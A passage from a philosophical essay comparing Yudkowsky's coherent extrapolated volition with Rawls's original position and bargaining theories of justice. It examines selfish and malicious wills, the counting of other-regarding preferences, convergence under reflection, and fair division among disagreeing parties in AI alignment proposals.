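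Yudkowsky explained extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known. This better-informed choice is Fred's volition, and the AI would predict it from a detailed model of his mind. The prediction becomes less trustworthy as it moves further from the real Fred. Yudkowsky called the distance short if Fred would readily agree with the result once it was explained, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if Fred could make no sense of it.

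Yudkowsky proposed CEV only as a starting point, since extrapolated humanity might prefer some other procedure or none. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the reference site Arbital, to which he contributed, describes CEV as an ideal for people who are already extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. It advises against trying CEV first.

### Comparison with the original position

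Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's idea. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) suggested choosing fair principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Neither source applies Barry's distinction between mutual advantage and impartiality to CEV. That application and the comparison in the table are inferences from what Rawls and Yudkowsky wrote.

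| | Original position | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| What the choosers know | General facts, but not who they are | More than they know now, including about themselves |
| What they want | The largest share of primary goods | Whatever they would want after extrapolation |
| Whether they must agree | Yes, unanimously and once and for all | No, the AI acts where their wishes cohere and leaves other matters open |
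| Their concern for others | Set aside | Kept, whether kind or hostile |

Rawls takes knowledge away from the choosers, while Yudkowsky adds to it, and added knowledge can make a self-interested person less willing to accept equality. Behind the veil, the landowner in the earlier example cannot estimate his chance of remaining a landowner. In CEV he would know that chance better than any real landowner does, and if his position is secure, he would have even more reason to oppose an equal division unless he cares about the tenants.

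Agreement is also harder to reach in CEV than in the original position, because the people in CEV keep their different characters, whereas Rawls's parties all reason alike. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing in common, in which case the AI should stop safely rather than force an answer.

CEV starts from people's actual concerns, including their selfishness and grudges, and works out what those concerns would become. Yudkowsky's list of what the AI would find in people includes love, fairness, compassion, self-reliance and mischief. He does not tell the extrapolated people to seek their own advantage or to look for terms that others could accept, so CEV adopts neither of the motives that Barry contrasted.

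Impartiality enters the proposal through the programmers. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair for him to own the world. Anyone else may advise the programmers on Dennis's claim, but the programmers will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it, so even a selfish adviser has no reason to recommend listening to people like Dennis. Yudkowsky also asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake, and he resolved to follow that advice himself. This resembles Rawls's device of letting an enemy assign people their places.

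Deleting names is a much weaker requirement than the veil of ignorance. An adviser who owns most of the world's computers can, without naming anyone, recommend letting everyone do as they like with their own computers. The requirement also applies only to advice about how to build the AI. Once the AI is running, the extrapolated people know who they are.

Barry's charge against Rawls doesn't apply directly to CEV, because nobody has stipulated that the idealized people are self-interested. CEV is closer to a parent letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. Like the parent, the programmers want to be fair, and they hand the decision to people who may not want to be. But the parent knows that the rule produces equal shares even if both children are greedy. CEV has no comparable safeguard, so its fairness depends on how fair the idealized people turn out to be.

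### Whether the clauses add moral content

Knowing more and thinking faster correct mistakes. Fred finds the right box, and someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes sees a simpler way. Such corrections can also remove hostility that rests on an error. On Arbital's page, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another person thinks he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness, until a printout of his emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. The printout changes his mind only because he would rather not act from bitterness, and a man content to be bitter could read it and still want the ban.

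The clause about the people we wished we were is supposed to deal with such feelings. In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope would grow even after Fred stopped believing in celestial beings. With his hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the AI does not count the murder as part of his volition.

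Now suppose that Fred admires merciless warriors and is ashamed of the pity that makes him hesitate. The same clause would strengthen his hatred and remove the pity. It makes people kinder only if they already wish to be kinder. Yudkowsky distinguished what is human, meaning what we are, from what is humane, meaning what we wish we were. The word "humane" suggests that he expected people to wish to be kinder. He thought most people have some wish of this kind, but said he was relying on intuition and called this "worthless reasoning".

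The clause also favours people's wishes about their desires over the desires themselves. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a woman who wants her colleague to suffer but wishes that she did not. He asks why the desire about her desires should win. Most people would answer that cruelty is bad, but that is a moral reason, and it would not apply to the warrior's wish to be rid of his pity.

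The clause "had grown up farther together" has the clearest moral content. Its ordinary purpose is to make the model realistic, since people form their views in company and the AI should not model them as if each had grown up alone. Yudkowsky also wanted it to include the social forces "contributing to niceness". But people who grow up together also pass on feuds and contempt for outsiders. If the AI models every social influence, the clause may make some people more sociable and others more hostile. If it selects the influences that make people nice, somebody has decided in advance that niceness matters. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by letting the extrapolated people judge which influences should count, but then the selection depends on how good their judgement is.

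### Selfish and malicious wills

Yudkowsky considered what would happen if only a fifth of humanity cared about being nice. He thought selfishness would stop the rest from voting for a world that was terrible for them. But they might agree to let anyone with computing power use it as they please, even to create conscious beings and torture them. This would not harm the selfish majority, and the victims would not yet exist to object. The majority might also vote to exclude the nice minority from the procedure. He called the danger "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it.

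Hobbes's answer to selfishness does not help here, because it relied on people needing one another's cooperation. The majority in this example has nothing to fear or gain from the tortured beings, and the AI carries out the decision. Like the animals and future generations whom mutual advantage leaves out, the victims are protected only if enough voters happen to care about them.

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the AI. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought that programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. He allowed for a Last Judge, who could inspect the outcome and switch the AI off but could not change the outcome. If the attempt failed, the programmers might start again from an idealized human with "an initial push toward altruism", though he would allow them only about three attempts. Such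 a push would give the choosers a motive after all, and it raises the question of how benevolent they should be, which Rawls had asked about benevolent parties.

The later page describes a different fallback for a case in which 90 per cent of people would accept the ownership and abuse of artificial beings. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors and asks them only to approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and if they reject the new result, the AI shuts down. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others disregard him.

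This defence is close to Gibbard's motive of treating well those who would do the same. The filter is stricter than mutual advantage, because it depends on what people would do if they needed no one else. Plato's Glaucon thought everyone in that position would act unjustly. If he was right, the filter would leave very little of anyone's will. If he was wrong, it would leave people who are at least partly impartial, but only because the designers had removed the rest.

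Malicious people are a greater danger than selfish ones, because they will accept losses to make others suffer. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how malicious people could exploit a negotiation that starts from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The lottery then has an expected value of *0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100*, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The others would give up almost everything to avoid the lottery.

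This is the threat advantage that Barry objected to in the case of Luke and Matthew. The minority's wish for hell is genuine, like Matthew's tolerance of noise, and it wins them the future. The note accepts the objection as a sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery. But that reason is about what people should be able to gain by being dangerous, and it does not come from the negotiators' own preferences.

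Other writers would restrict what idealized people may choose. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, calls CEV "volitional all the way down", because under CEV only what people would want makes an outcome correct. If idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people. *Position* instead recommends a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealized wishes could not override. It compares these to Rawls's primary goods because they are useful for almost any goal. Those goals include selfish ones, so such a floor would not stop an honest and predictable AI from carrying out the selfish majority's wishes.

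### Counting concern for others

Kind concern can also lead to unfairness if the AI simply adds people's wishes together. Suppose A and B are friends, and each gives the other's welfare half the weight of his own. C cares only about himself, and nobody else cares about him. If *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well their lives go, the sum of the three wills is

*(a + ½b) + (b + ½a) + c = 1.5a + 1.5b + c*.

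If a medical treatment would benefit A by 10 or C by 14, the sum is 15 for treating A and 14 for treating C. A gets the treatment, even though C would gain more from it, because C has no friends. The imbalance grows if A and B also take pleasure in each other's pleasure in the friendship. The formula used earlier for people who care about one another's satisfaction then gives A, B and C weights of 2, 2 and 1.

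The result depends on how an AI combines wishes, and Yudkowsky did not propose simply adding them. If each person had a fixed amount of influence to divide, A and B would each give two-thirds to themselves and a third to the other, and all three people would end up with a weight of 1. A person who loved others would then have less influence left for herself. But Yudkowsky wanted more strongly felt wishes to count for more, and he did not fix each person's total influence.

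Dworkin had objected to counting such wishes at all. He called them external preferences, which are about what other people should have, as opposed to personal preferences about one's own life. If a calculation includes both, how well someone does depends partly on how much other people like or respect him, even though it was supposed to treat everyone equally. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reports that the economist Paul Milgrom made a similar complaint about double counting.

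Hostile preferences make the objection more serious. Yudkowsky expected hatred to cancel out, as when two peoples hate each other, while the wishes of those who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Hatred between equal groups does cancel out, but hatred directed at one target adds up too. If C gives his own welfare a weight of 1, and A and B each give it −½, its total weight is zero. In a large population, very mild hostility is enough. If a million people each gave a despised man's welfare −1/1,000 of the weight they give their own, they would together outweigh his concern for himself by about a thousand to one, and an AI that added up their wishes would try to harm him. Yudkowsky could reply that most of this hostility would not survive extrapolation, which depends on what people are like, and that the man's strong objection should block a plan the others care little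 about, which depends on a rule for settling conflicts.

Removing external preferences would protect the friendless and the hated. Mori derives a version of this removal from a principle of individual sovereignty, which says that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. He also assumes that people and society maximize expected utility, and that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. It follows that society must maximize a weighted sum of how well each person does by their own standards, and that concern for others can affect only the weights.

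The drawback is that society may refuse something everybody wants. Suppose A and B could each give up 1 so that C gains 1.5, and both care about C as much as about themselves. Counting C's gain as his own, each comes out ahead by 0.5, so all three want the transfer. But A and B's personal losses add up to 2, which is more than C gains, so with equal weights society forbids it. Mori knows that his approach gives up the principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers, and he cites arguments that this principle is less convincing when people have preferences about one another's lives.

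His proposal for choosing the weights does not help someone like C. He would compare each pair of people by taking the geometric mean of everyone's views about their relative importance, and he assumes everyone cares at least a little about everyone else. Suppose each friend gives C's welfare a weight of 0.1, and C gives theirs the same weight. Then A thinks A's welfare matters 10 times as much as C's, B thinks it matters 5 times as much, and C thinks it matters a tenth as much. The geometric mean is about 1.7, so C does slightly worse than he did under the original sum.

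Removing external preferences would also exclude people's wishes on behalf of others. Arbital argues that a small minority with strong feelings about animals could protect them under CEV, because few people would greatly want to hurt them. That protection comes entirely from external preferences, and any objection to torturing artificial beings is also an external preference. A theorist who excludes these preferences would have to give animals and artificial beings a vote or protect them by a rule, and either choice would rely on a moral judgement that did not come from the wishes being counted. Rawls had the same difficulty with mutual disinterest, which excluded compassion from the original position along with envy.

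### Whether reflection makes people impartial

These dangers would matter little if people became impartial once they understood enough. Arbital lists earlier versions of Yudkowsky's idea, the ideal-advisor theories of Harsanyi and Peter Railton, in which what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of her would want. Such an advisor considers how one person's life should go, and she can know everything about other people without giving them equal weight. Her knowledge may not even make her sympathize with the person she advises, which is why utilitarians had to give their ideal spectator sympathy as well as knowledge. A reader commenting on the CEV page recalls an objection that the advisor might find an ordinary life so poor compared with her own that she would recommend ending it.

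The experiments described earlier had mixed results. Durante and colleagues' participants followed their own interests once they knew their rank, but Konow's stakeholders moved towards the outside judges' view when they had relevant information. These findings are compatible because learning about a dispute can correct a biased judgement, while learning about one's own advantage can create a bias. CEV supplies both kinds of information, and Yudkowsky also imagined years of reflection, far more than any of the participants had.

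It may also be unclear what a person would conclude after reflection. Carlsmith argues that people cannot simply defer to the selves they would become in ideal conditions and must partly create their values. He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her idealized self is an egoist if full information includes reading the novel, but still an altruist if the novel counts as brainwashing. Someone who already prefers altruism can easily call the egoist result a distortion, but the procedure was supposed to test that preference.

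In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) calls the claim that most human beings would converge on similar values strong, convenient and so far undefended. People want pleasure and status for themselves and good things for their families and communities, and he sees no guarantee that these attachments would fade. Two perfectly informed egoists, Bob and Sally, could agree on every fact and still disagree about which of them should have the prize. He does not conclude that other people's values are worthless to us, and he expects many people would produce a reasonably good future.

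William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They think present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection, because people have reflected so little so far. Walkers who set out from one spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people would act on what their reflective selves wanted. For example, someone might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would no longer favour her over a stranger.

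The best argument for optimism in Forethought's essay concerns wealth. People tire of spending on themselves sooner than they tire of spending on good causes, so a person with even a weak concern for others might give away most of a vast fortune. Forethought tests this roughly against the behaviour of billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion. At a return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. This is weak evidence, as the essay says, because many of them may plan to give later and none is as rich as people might become, but it does suggest that people don't automatically become generous when they have more than they need.

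Some recent work on AI drops the expectation of convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to support human flourishing without assuming that it leads to one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions whether an idealized state reflects people's values more accurately than what they now say they want. That doubt is reasonable when the idealized person is very unlike the real one. It is less persuasive in the case of Fred and the diamond, because Fred would thank anyone who gave him the other box.

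Most of these arguments concern whether people would come to share a view of what is good, which Barry's impartiality does not require. A religious believer and an atheist can keep their opposed ideals and still both refuse to impose terms that the other could reasonably reject. So reflective people could become impartial in Barry's sense without converging on anything else. But each of them would have to care about justifying herself to the others, and extra knowledge gives her that motive only if she is already disposed to respond to it that way.

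## How would idealized wills that disagree be reconciled?

People who had become wiser and kinder might still want different things. Suppose that, after extrapolation, Ruth wants to spend 100 units of resources on restoring forests and Omar wants to spend the same 100 units on hospitals. Neither wants anything for themselves, but an AI that acts for both still needs a rule for dividing the units. The rule can reflect their bargaining power or ignore it, so Barry's distinction applies no matter how generous Ruth and Omar are.

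If neither could get anything without an agreement, Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives them 50 each. If Ruth could instead secure 60 units on her own and Omar 10, the product of their gains would be *(x − 60)(90 − x)*, where *x* is Ruth's share. This is largest when *x* is 75, so Ruth gets 75 units. She has a threat advantage like Matthew's, even though she would spend every unit on trees.

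A third person, Lena, wants to build schools but could secure nothing alone. Ruth and Omar can divide everything without her. If the AI's designers require her consent as well, the three split the 30 units gained by agreement equally under Nash's rule. Under a rule of equal claims, what each could have secured alone doesn't affect the division.

| Rule | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar bargain without Lena | 75 | 25 | 0 |
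| Nash's rule, with everyone's consent required | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal claims | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |

Lena gets her 10 units only because somebody decided that her consent mattered. Nash's rule does not determine whose consent matters, and Lena's bargaining position gives the others no reason to decide that hers does.

CEV has no settled rule for reconciling idealized wills that disagree. Yudkowsky sketched a rule in which the AI would need wider agreement to steer the future than to prevent something. He then decided that extrapolated humanity should choose its own rules for compromise, but people who disagree about how to compromise would still need some rule for making that choice.

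When people's wishes do not cohere, the AI could leave the matter open. That works for Arbital's example of pizza toppings, because everyone can have their own. It is not neutral when 100 units are to be divided, because Ruth takes her 60 if the AI does not intervene. Arbital also discusses two people who want different juices when the AI can bring only one. It suggests finding a juice that both like and, failing that, tossing a coin, which gives them equal chances even if one of them could have grabbed the jug.

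### Why CEV includes everyone

Yudkowsky's impartial reason for including all living people was that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI starts out, which is a reason of mutual advantage because everyone gains if there is no fight.

Arbital develops the second reason. Alice cannot expect strangers to support an AI that follows her will rather than Bob's, unless they think hers is closer to their own. Extrapolating everyone's will is the obvious proposal for them all to agree on. Arbital compares people in this position to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. It adds that people can agree more easily before anyone has seen the answer. Not knowing the answer works like a thin veil of ignorance, but it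 does not help win over a group that already expects the rest of humanity to outvote it.

The two reasons can also support different divisions. Ruth's 60 units and Omar's 10 could be what each expects from a fight that would destroy 30 units and give Ruth six chances in seven of winning the other 70. An equal split gives her only 50, so she would rather fight. More generally, if a fight leaves *R* units and she wins them with probability *p*, she prefers an equal split only when *pR* is less than 50. If the fight would destroy more than half of the total, even someone certain to win does better by sharing equally, and both reasons support equal shares. The reasons conflict when one side could win without destroying much, as a company might if it completed a superintelligence well before its rivals.

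Yudkowsky set aside projects whose leaders simply want to take over the world. He asked whether the remaining, more cautious projects would have anything to fight over, and said he did not know. He therefore addresses his argument from peace to people who already have some scruples about winning.

A reader commenting on Arbital's page argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to defect, since they would lose most of the influence they have now. The reader also imagines a rich woman who wants votes to follow present influence and a mother of many children who wants votes for future generations, and doubts that any of these proposals is an obvious point of agreement. This is a good objection to the argument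 from peace, but it does not address the claim that programmers deserve no extra votes.

The contributors' veto described earlier is a partial concession to people with power. Arbital would weight the contributors' wills by how much each contributed, and argues that fairness does not oblige them to run an AI they would regret having built. They would compare the result with a world in which they never built it. But Arbital would remove from their extrapolated wills any thought of rejecting an acceptable result in the hope of a better one. The contributors could then use the veto to avoid a disaster but not to raise their share, which is close to Barry's demand that bargaining power should not turn into advantage.

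### Trade between people with different values

Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, discussed in the previous section, puts more hope in trade than in agreement. Someone who cares about litter might start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good society could have the Milky Way, and utilitarians the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, and the exact division would matter much less to them than it does to Ruth and Omar.

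Trade helps less when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might together create beings who have both, but two people who worship rival gods cannot combine their aims. Forethought expects particularly small gains from trade between groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing.

The baseline is whatever each party controls before trading. Forethought acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on how power is distributed and on what would happen without a deal. Its proposal therefore belongs with justice as mutual advantage, although the essay is mainly about how good the future will be rather than how fairly people share it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts, which would answer Barry's argument about secret cheating but not his objection to threat advantage.

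Threats could make the problem worse. Suppose Omar also cares about animals, and Ruth can credibly threaten to have some mistreated. If this would be as bad for Omar as losing 20 units, his fallback drops from 10 to −10, and Nash's rule now gives Ruth 85 and Omar 15. Omar loses 10 units because he cares about animals, even though Ruth never carries out the threat. Forethought warns that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to people who are willing. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, because those who profit from threats would have little reason to agree unless they feared worse ones from somebody else.

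### AI that works out what people would agree to

An AI could also estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use Scanlon's term "contractualism" for their approach, but their definition of a contract resembles Gauthier's. Self-interested agents join it freely because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. They suggest the Nash product, with non-cooperation as the baseline, as one way to measure the benefit.

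An AI will rarely have the time or information to compute this, so Levine and colleagues give it several shortcuts. It can follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation among the people involved. It should pick the shortcut whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and effort it takes.

Levine and colleagues tried this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot reach her. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, only the rule-breaker would gain much. Models told to follow rules often went wrong when an exception would have helped everyone. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right, but they produced the most text. The results for models told to choose a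 method to suit the case fell in between.

The experiment shows that models can save effort on easy cases, but it does not test whether bargaining is fair. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard. An impartial judge would probably give the same answers, because whenever the correct answer is to break the rule, the person it protects benefits. None of the cases resembles Lena's, where two people can benefit each other by ignoring a third.

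Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion. This would stop Ruth from relying on a fight, but if she can secure 60 units simply because she owns more, she keeps her advantage. They also offer a shortcut that could remove that advantage. An AI may use fixed weights for different people's welfare, and they suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. If each extra unit does less good than the one before, and does as much good for Ruth as for Omar, equal weights lead to a 50/50 split. Ruth would refuse that split if she could get 60 alone, so the shortcut is a poor approximation of the bargain. Levine and colleagues also list reasonable rejection as an alternative standard, and think much of their framework would survive the change.

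Two of the paper's co-authors, Gabriel and Franklin, have since proposed such a shift. Their *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* recommends a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, had already worked with Geoff Keeling on an account of AI alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", the subtitle of a 2025 article listed on Keeling's PhilPeople page. According to a University of Oxford summary of a talk on the same idea, developers need to justify AI systems to the people they affect, and should take the systems' principles from fair processes. On this view, Ruth's ability to secure 60 units would not by itself justify anything to Lena.

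Justifying a rule to someone requires knowing why she objects to it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of preferences leaves this out. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings make a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. An AI that stored only people's preferences could simulate a bargain under Nash's rule, which needs only numbers for how much each side gains, but it could not properly apply Scanlon's test, which depends on what burden a person would bear. Edelman and colleagues want AI to store reasons and values as well. Their examples include both contractualist reasoning and systems for finding deals in which everybody wins, so richer information would not by itself settle which kind of justice to pursue.

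### Choosing principles for AI behind a veil

In 2020, Gabriel proposed choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance. He preferred general principles to a large collection of separate judgements, partly because the public can understand and debate principles more easily. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023).

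Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer players, though in most of the studies participants thought the other players were human. Some players' fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the group's total harvest, which meant helping players who already had the best fields. Participants behind the veil made this choice without knowing which field was theirs, while those in the control condition knew.

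The veil made people more likely to choose help for the worst off, multiplying the odds by about 9 in the first study and by 2.6 and 2.2 in two larger studies of about 890 people each. The effect was not statistically significant in a smaller study that replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Perhaps phrases such as "most disadvantaged" prompt people to think about fairness, and the veil has less effect without them.

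Weidinger and colleagues concluded that people behind the veil were moved mainly by fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for under 7 per cent. This comparison is biased towards fairness, because participants explained this particular choice after making it, whereas the risk questions were general. In another study, participants knew that the other players were computer programs, and the veil still multiplied the odds by 4.5. People have little reason to be fair to a program, so some of these participants were probably protecting themselves.

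The researchers also asked participants what they would choose in a further round after moving to a different field. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now do better under the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Participants who knew they had a poor field could have chosen to help the worst off out of self-interest, and unsurprisingly, many of them switched when they got a better one. The difference may therefore not mean that the veil made people more committed.

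If a unit is worth the same to all three people, a veil makes it clear how to divide the 100 units. Someone with an equal chance of being Ruth, Omar or Lena expects 33⅓ units under every rule in the table, so she prefers equal shares if she is even slightly cautious. But CEV makes people better informed about who they are, so the veil would have to come earlier, when people choose the rule for combining their wills. It would also have to hide from Ruth that she is the one who could secure 60 units.

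### Those who have no vote

CEV counts only living humans. Arbital gives two reasons for not extrapolating other mammals: we might be wrong that they matter morally, and their extrapolated wills might be bizarre. For example, an animal raised to godlike power might want to rule over other animals that are suffering. But Arbital acknowledges that similar reasons would justify counting only the people who contributed to the project.

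According to Arbital, the two cases differ because animals do not sponsor the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out. The same is true of the dead. The physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". These are reasons of mutual advantage, since they depend on who could cause trouble.

Yet Arbital includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and they could not cause trouble either. It gives three reasons: their relatives might take offence, counting every living human keeps the boundary simple, and ignoring powerless living people would be acting like a jerk. The last reason is impartial, and it is hard to confine to humans. An uncontacted tribe has no more power over an AI company than a herd of elephants does, so a designer who considered only power would leave out both. Even if elephants should not have a vote, an impartial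 designer would have to explain why their suffering does not give them a claim.

CEV's defenders can reply that starting with only humans leaves open whether animals should later get a say. Yudkowsky would let the majority of extrapolated wills decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship, and he listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that later generations might regard as we regard slavery. Mistakenly giving animals votes at the start might be hard to undo. That is a reasonable argument for withholding votes at first, but withholding them makes the animals' protection depend on what the majority comes to care about.

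Giving everyone a vote may not protect them all. Yudkowsky doubted that an infant's will, extrapolated by itself, would include growing into an ordinary human being. He had the same doubt about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call rescue. He therefore preferred a procedure that counts the majority's concern for them. Sesha, too, might be protected less by her own vote than by what other people want for her.

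If only a minority cares about animals, Arbital calls it reasonable for that minority to use some of its influence to protect them. In the example, if Lena were the only one who cared, she would have to use part of her third of the influence. This may be fair between Lena and the others, but the people who would harm the animals give up no influence to be allowed to do so. A trustee for the animals could object that their protection shouldn't depend on someone giving up influence for them.

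Forethought sees the same possibility for digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences. If treating them well is cheap, a minority who cares could buy them much better lives. But many past reforms happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day cannot do that, and neither can people who do not yet exist. Designers might even build digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. If only a few people hold power when the bargaining starts, it is also less likely that any of them will care.

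### Whether the powerful would accept fair terms

A designer who wants to help Omar may still have a reason to give Ruth more than a third. If Ruth rejects equal shares and takes her 60 units, Omar gets 10 and Lena gets nothing, whereas under the bargain Omar gets 25. This is a serious argument for mutual advantage, because the people best able to wreck an agreement have a reason to keep it even if they aren't convinced that everyone's claims are equal.

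However, it supports a smaller concession than Nash's rule makes. Ruth gains from any agreement that gives her more than 60. The rest of her 75 comes from the rule for sharing the gains, and designers who could make her a final offer would not need to give her the rest. They could give Ruth just over 60 and divide the remainder almost equally between Omar and Lena, and all three would do better than they could alone.

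Lena's share would still be insecure. Ruth and Omar could both do better by returning to their private deal of 75 and 25. Any deal that gives Lena something leaves the other two with less in total than they could get without her. She keeps her share only if Ruth or Omar refuses to cut her out, or if someone else stops them. Neither self-interest among the powerful nor devotion to forests and hospitals can provide that protection.

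The argument from stability also weakens once the AI is running. An ordinary agreement needs the continuing support of people who could break it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could enforce the terms itself. The designers would need Ruth's consent only until the AI was running, but her larger share might last forever, even if she got it by being two years ahead of everyone else on the day of the agreement. Extrapolated humanity could replace the AI's original rules, but that would help only if Ruth had no extra weight in the decision. The designers could offer her more resources but only an equal vote on later changes. She might refuse, because the others could then vote to take the resources back.
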